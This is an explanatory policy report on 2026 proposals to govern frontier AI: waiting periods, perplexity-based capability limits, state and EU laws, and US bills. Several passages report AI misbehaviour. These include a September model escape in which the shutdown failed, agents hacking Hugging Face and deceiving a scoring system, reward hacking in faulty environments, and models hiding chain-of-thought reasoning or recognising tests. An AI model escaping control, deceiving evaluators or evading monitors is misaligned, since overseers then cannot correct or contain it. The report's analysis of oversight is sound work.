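A leading company gains if a law prevents its competitors from catching up. In June, Mint acknowledged this reason for cynicism but said Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, was harsher, calling the company's talk of a pause "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of its share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

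The November plan would also benefit Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic was about to delay its own next model by at least six weeks. A law that also slowed Google would reduce the competitive disadvantage of that delay. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues more broadly in Freedom Bunker that only companies with large legal teams can cope with such rules, which lets the incumbents write the rules and then shut others out.

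The June thresholds partly address this by exempting any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, so a start-up would face the rules only once it was large. The waiting period might even favour companies that are behind if, like Anthropic's voluntary version, it applied only to models that advance the frontier. A follower could then use its latest model at once while the leader had to wait.

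Anthropic's lobbying supports its critics' case better than its essays do. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Bullock points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported is the October draft, which contained little of what Amodei now recommends. Amodei has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that somebody else write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

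### Whether officials could be trusted with the power

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. A regulator might block a model to punish a company the president dislikes, or approve a dangerous one to please a friend. Anthropic has reason to fear this. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Safak.

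In June Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism, and in November he called for a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The October draft offered the most protection because a judge would have made the decision. Even Bullock, who preferred stronger powers, conceded that an emergency shutdown authority would be among the easiest to abuse.

A court hearing could take too long, however, if a model is already attacking other computers. A law could let officials suspend a model for a few days and require a judge to approve anything longer. That would not help if the regulator chose not to act, which is a real possibility under an administration that opposes slowing AI. Letting states go further, as Amodei wants, would provide some protection against that.

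### China and the case against a full pause

If American companies wait and Chinese companies do not, the American lead will shrink. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A 75-day wait per generation would delay American companies by up to 225 days over three generations, enough to use up a six-month lead, and by up to 375 days over five, enough to use up a one-year lead. Continued research with older models would reduce the loss, but the objection is serious.

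Amodei replies that the United States can slow China down at the same time. He wants strong controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to China's remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights and research secrets. He would also crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, slower American progress would also leave them less to copy. His argument depends on effective controls, so a long waiting period is riskier while they still have gaps.

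The China objection is also one of Amodei's reasons for calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Another is his belief that companies can build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains why he nevertheless wants to slow down now, although he saw little sense in it in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and researchers could use extra time to learn from them. This argument for letting safety research catch up applies to a temporary pause as well as to a slower pace.

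thezvi finds no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei thinks companies can build superhuman AI safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country and company. If fear of authoritarian states is his main reason, he should welcome such a pause, provided that others could verify it. If he mainly trusts careful companies to get it right, no treaty would change his mind.

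## OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his plan for a waiting period, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable a model may become, which the waiting period would not set. AI developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a company would cross each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of AI's progress and could encourage riskier training.

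### The two principles

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, companies would mainly have to demonstrate monitorability, which is how reliably people can see and understand what a model is doing.

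The safeguard requirement is an if-then commitment, so a company whose safeguards kept improving could keep building more capable AI. The limit on capability relative to people could stop a company even if its safeguards worked. It is also stricter than OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of a yearly limit on capability growth, which would have let AI eventually surpass people by any margin.

Altman had been moving towards this position for some months. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called the new proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would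 matter a lot.

The proposal doesn't define "relative to people." If it means people working with AI assistants, better AI could raise the limit, because better assistants make people more capable. If it means people working alone, the limit would hardly change.

Altman and Brockman also promised that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other companies to promise the same. The promise restricts a company little until somebody defines control, because the company can go on believing that it has control.

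### Whether an aligned system could be beyond control

Altman and Brockman argue that a system vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. This sounds contradictory, because the developers and users of an aligned system presumably want to be able to correct it or switch it off.

The argument makes more sense as a warning about passive loss of control. Suppose a government asks an aligned system to redesign the country's pensions. The system proposes 10,000 connected changes, answers every question honestly and would withdraw the plan if told to. Officials can still refuse, but they can't tell whether the plan is good, so they have no sound basis for refusing. After a few years of such decisions, they may approve whatever the system recommends.

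People already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient can't check a surgeon's judgement but can ask for a second opinion, and a hospital can compare surgeons' results. Officials could likewise ask another AI system to review the pension plan, or try it in one region first. Those checks are weaker if the results take decades to appear or if nobody understands the reviewer either. Control would therefore be harder, but the argument doesn't show it would be impossible.

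Altman and Brockman would have a stronger case if they did not assume perfect alignment. Nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned, and the less people understand a model, the harder it is to tell whether it has good intentions or only behaves well when observed. A capability limit could keep models at a level where people can still check their alignment.

OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would not stop people from handing decisions to weaker systems. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who observes that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of it. thezvi points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or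 implement one.

### Why OpenAI chose perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common limits eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Models had largely mastered the tests for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4, so researchers could no longer use those tests to tell which model was better. But they can keep measuring perplexity, or its logarithm, known as loss, on the same text for years.

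Benchmarks also measure only abilities that somebody thought to test. Pachocki expects more surprises as loss falls, and a limit on loss could apply before anyone knew what those surprises were. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that a company can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that may bring new risks.

Under one possible threshold, no company would train a model to a loss below 0.70 on an agreed text until outside testers confirmed that its monitoring met a stated standard. The 0.70 figure is an illustration, because Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. A loss of 0.70 is the top of the range in which he expects the next surprises.

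OpenAI is close to that range. Its best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 凤凰网. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate METR calculated for OpenAI's recent models, the company will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. The industry would have until roughly February 2027 to agree on a monitoring standard, or OpenAI would have to wait for one.

### Monitorability as the first condition

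Companies now monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A second model can search this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to falsify a test result. This works only if the text includes the reasoning behind the misbehaviour.

Better pretraining weakens the method, because a model can solve more problems without writing out the steps. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has seen this happen as loss falls, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked, so a model might be able to hide its reasoning.

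Pachocki gives a successor to these monitors as an example of a milestone, but he does not describe a test for one. Evaluators could stage 1,000 acts of sabotage and require the monitor to catch 990, but this would cover only the kinds of sabotage they had thought of. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the test, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them.

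Even a perfect monitor would not be enough. OpenAI's monitoring detected September's escape quickly, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and a threshold that required only monitorability would not have covered that shutdown.

### Problems with comparing scores

A model's loss depends on the text used to test it. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code, and Pachocki concedes that this is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A company could also lower its model's loss by training it on more code of a similar kind, without improving it much at anything else.

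Different companies' loss figures are hard to compare for the same reason. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's text, and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

Even if companies tested their models on the same text, their reported losses would not be directly comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,200 bytes (roughly 1,200 letters) equally well. One company divides the passage into 300 tokens and reports an average loss of 0.8 per token. The other divides it into 400 tokens and reports 0.6. The total loss is 240 in both cases, but the second model would appear better because its reported loss is 25% lower.

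Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte instead, according to thezvi. This spreads the total loss over the length of the text, however a company divides it:

bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example would score about 0.29. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model with OpenAI's without this conversion because it had access to OpenAI's test text, but Suleyman called that access a special case.

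Outsiders without that access can't check OpenAI's figures. If OpenAI published the text, other developers could train on it and their scores would no longer mean much. An independent body could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it, but it would need access to models before release.

Loss also has a floor, since nobody can predict every word of a text, but its value is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 would remove a seventh of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so if thresholds were set at equal intervals, each could be more dangerous to cross than the last.

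Even a perfectly comparable score would not show how far AI exceeds people. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that capability indexes share a problem with IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. A limit of "twice as smart as people" would therefore have no clear meaning on either scale.

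### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own. He agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thinks a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. The table, with figures from 凤凰网, compares the loss of some Claude models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
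| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan emphasises the Sonnet models, which gained more than ten points through later training with no change in loss. Longer reasoning also improves results without lowering loss, as Pachocki had conceded. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates a minimum level of ability, but a high loss does not rule out much greater ability.

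The newer models are better evidence for Pachocki's view. Among the seven from 2026, models with lower loss scored higher, except for the unreleased August model. Loss might therefore work reasonably well as a warning today, although a company could break the connection by changing its training methods.

Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining loss to encourage such changes. Companies normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want it to look high. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) falls near the end of pretraining, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. The model might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or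 lie about the results.

Evaluators with access to a model could limit this manipulation. For example, they might give every model the same short final stage of pretraining before measuring its loss. But they would have to keep up with new training methods, which the companies would know better than the evaluators.

Kaplan's more serious objection is that companies would compensate for weaker pretraining with more reinforcement learning. They could start from a smaller model and reward it much more intensively for completing tasks. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in even one environment's rewards can teach a model to cheat for a high score. 凤凰网 reports that some recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

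Kaplan supports his claim that stronger pretraining is safer with automated misalignment scores for four models that went through later training together. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models became larger. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if a company gave a small model far more reinforcement learning than usual, which is what he fears.

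Kaplan accepts that better pretrained models can hide more of their reasoning, but he thinks companies can offset this by making their monitoring models stronger too. According to IT之家, he would have these monitors look for specific misconduct, such as escaping a restricted environment or tampering with an evaluation. Pachocki doubts that progress on monitoring can keep up with a sudden acceleration in pretraining.

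Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman all want to combine perplexity with other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. They still disagree about how much weight to give loss.

### Other ways to measure capability

Kaplan proposes three measures to use alongside loss: a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures on unreleased models. He also supports Amodei's waiting period, which would give evaluators time for these checks.

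An index captures gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't measure. But evaluators can calculate it only after that training, when the model already has the abilities. They also have to replace benchmarks as models master them, and the result depends on which benchmarks they choose, as the differences among Epoch AI's measures of progress show. AECI is Anthropic's own index, and the company tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only in their public ones. AECI would therefore need changes before both companies could rely on it.

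A compute threshold is simpler. It applies once a company trains a model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Regulators can estimate the total from the number of chips and the length of the training run, without a test text or a finished model. For instance, 10,000 chips each performing 10^15 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days.

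*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were relying on the size of pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less, even when they advanced the frontier. State laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold, according to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com). Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single run.

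Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. A lower threshold would cover more of today's strong models, but further progress could make it ineffective in the same way. Loss at least reflects better pretraining algorithms, so it is a better guide to capability than computation alone. Computation may still help decide which companies have to report their other results.

### What the proposal leaves undecided

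OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit or a process for choosing one. A limit just below the best current model would force companies to prepare now, while a much higher one might let them gain dangerous abilities before it applied. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders also wanted people to set limits on AI democratically, but admitted they did not yet know how to design the mechanism, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare pentru a preveni distrugerea*.

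OpenAI also doesn't specify who would judge whether safeguards are sufficient. As worded, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive test should stop a company from going further. This is stricter than Amodei's suggestion that the government could block models that present an unacceptable risk. That advantage would disappear if each company could decide for itself that it had met the standard.

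OpenAI also does not say what would happen if a model exceeded the limit. A company can monitor its loss during training and stop at the limit, but it might also discover afterwards that a model had crossed it. The agreement would have to specify whether the company must delete that model, block access to it or stop improving it. Models with published weights need a separate rule, because anyone with enough computers could train them past the limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether developers of such models, or OpenAI's rivals, would accept a common cap.

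OpenAI's proposal gives governments no specific role, although Altman expects the company to work with them at times. He thinks perplexity could be discussed at the standards meetings promised in the White House accord. The companies could agree on a test text there fairly quickly, but a limit agreed under the accord would still lack penalties and carry an antitrust risk.

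## Laws in force and bills before the US Congress

Frontier developers already have legal duties in California and the European Union, and will have them in New York from January 2027. These laws mainly require companies to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. Three bills in the US Congress would go further by letting the federal government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. President Trump could veto any of the three.

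### State laws in California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophic harms. State legislators then turned from liability to transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The first result was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

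SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and manages the dangers of using a model internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage.

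Companies must plan for possible causes of catastrophe, including a model that evades its developer's control. They must report an actual loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. California requires a report on such deception if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

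The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow these definitions are. It injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive a scoring system, in a test designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, but lawyers could argue at length over whether that deception made a disaster with 50 victims materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to bring the two closer together. It mainly differs in setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and that Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

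| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Similar to California | Evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity, incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
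| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which would hardly affect a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, since it takes in that much in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

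### The EU AI Act and models still in testing

The EU AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into this category unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks.

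The Act itself gives little detail on loss of control, but companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice that gives more. Signatories must analyse loss of control for every model in the category and decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. They also have five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

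Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the change. American legislators are still debating a similar power to block models.

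Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first companies to face these powers. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month because of the break-ins by their agents.

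Some lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, and the model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI intended to keep its agents inside one.

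The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if it began only at release. On this reading, the exemption protects research on models that never reach customers, while a company that intends to sell a model must manage its risks from the start. The text supports both readings, so a court may have to decide. If the companies win, the EU's rules will not cover incidents like the summer's if the model involved is not yet on sale.

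### The FRONTIER Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much of a company's internal work they cover. A fourth proposal, by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright.

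The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representative Lori Trahan introduced it in July with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and revised it in November. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, in which a company's duties depend on its size.

Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent, government-licensed verification organisation to assess its safety continuously. The verifiers could see unredacted records at any time, though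 they would not necessarily work inside the company.

No company would need approval before releasing a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophe is close to California's. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

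These limits partly answer the fear that officials would abuse such a power, and avoid the delay of asking a judge first, which Anthropic's draft bill would have required. The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But if the verifier found them inadequate and saw no imminent danger, the July version would give the Secretary no power to stop the model. Hashim and colleagues therefore describe the revised bill as having no binding federal safety standards.

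The July version covers loss of control more broadly than the state laws do. It lists loss of control as a reportable incident without stating that anyone must be hurt. It also lists deception of the developer, which FPF had found missing from an earlier draft in June.

### Licences under the MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. If the results were inconclusive, as they were for OpenAI's Astra, the regulator could withhold approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have to show that the danger was imminent.

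The idea of licensing powerful AI models lost support but has now returned. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that OpenAI once openly advocated such licences, before federal officials came to worry more about overregulation.

Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes how OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. A company that refuses such a request risks angering officials who can hurt it in other ways, so the practice works somewhat like a licence, but without published criteria or a way to appeal. A statute could add both, and even an opponent of licensing might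 prefer that to the current practice.

In his September piece *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors within AI companies. The main weakness of his bill is that it focuses on release, so it would do little about dangers during training and internal use.

### Embedded evaluators, liability and pacing in the SAFE AI Act

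The SAFE AI Act would address this problem more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, the evaluators would report to an agency that could act on their findings.

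The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. Depending on its final wording, the new rule could remove that requirement, because nobody disputes that the agents' attack was unintended. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that no regulator has foreseen. It is much less useful against the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

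The most novel part would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to frontier development. For instance, CAISI might cap the computing power a company gives to AI agents that do AI research. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

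Such limits could cover both Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's capability thresholds. A regulator that found companies making fewer but larger jumps in capability could restrict the size of the jumps. But the draft leaves CAISI to decide whether to set a limit and how to measure it, so OpenAI and Anthropic would end up arguing about perplexity before a regulator. Limits on inputs such as computing power, like a waiting period and for the same reason, would be easier to enforce than limits on capability.

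| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No | Yes | Models must meet government standards |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | No approval | Unacceptable danger; separate emergency orders |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | CAISI may impose them |

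### The AI Kill Switch Act

A narrower bill would make sure that companies can stop a model they have already released. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to Lieu's office, developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down a system, and the government's response would be graduated.

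Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

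The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September is a good argument for such a rule. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore not have applied to that escape or to the Hugging Face attack, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The sponsors could fix this by extending the bill to internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does.

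Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

### What an 18-month wait would mean

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency orders to halt a model. Most of its other measures, including the safety standards and embedded evaluators, would begin after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem.

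If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, its main measures would start on 1 January 2029. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and the measures would start just too late to affect it. If Anthropic kept producing a new generation of models every 45 days, it would complete about twelve between those dates.

In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, argues that full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as next summer, and that any measure to slow it must be in place within nine months. He is an advocate, and few forecasters expect it so soon. If he were right, only the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act could help, and an official would need some way of learning what companies were building to use it sensibly.

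CAISI needs the delay to write standards and hire people who can judge frontier models. In June, Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) put CAISI's annual funding at $15 million and proposed authorising $100 million. If an experienced evaluator cost $500,000 a year, the present budget would pay for 30 evaluators and nothing else. Congress could shorten the delay by raising CAISI's budget before passing a larger bill, or by having the simpler duties take effect first. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act allows 90.

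### The fight over preemption

Industry groups and the Trump administration have wanted Congress to override state AI laws so that companies face one set of rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the argument that consistent national standards support innovation and prevent a patchwork of state laws. A patchwork burdens companies if states define the same incident differently or demand separate audits, but the burden is smaller while New York largely follows California.

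Obernolte and Trahan tried to combine preemption with federal safety rules. Their Great American AI Act, a draft released in June, would have put a three-year hold on state laws about how companies develop AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three state laws for frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

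In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, which they expected the industry to use in court to strike down state measures.

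Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, sponsored an AI safety bill that passed a state House committee without dissent. In February the White House told the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died there. The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws is therefore partly among Republicans, some of whom defend state authority even when their president does not.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption. States could still regulate how people use AI, but could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The word "new" suggests that existing laws might survive, yet the summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. In November, Trahan changed the clause so that federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE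 AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in place.

Whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules matters most in California. Newsom has recommended much stronger rules, and Wiblin reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The state could order an emergency shutdown, place major companies under continuous independent evaluation, and cap the computing power that companies let AI use for AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses. With a federal floor, California could adopt these rules while Congress was still debating its own. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger risk than preemption by Congress.

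### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll does not show that AI decided the result, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that it seemed to do so only in some local races and ballot measures.

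The new majority will control committees, hearings and subpoenas from January. Before the election, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their own in the last weeks of the old Congress. Wiblin now hears in Washington that preemption is no longer being considered for those weeks. Bills that have not passed by 3 January will lapse, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce them.

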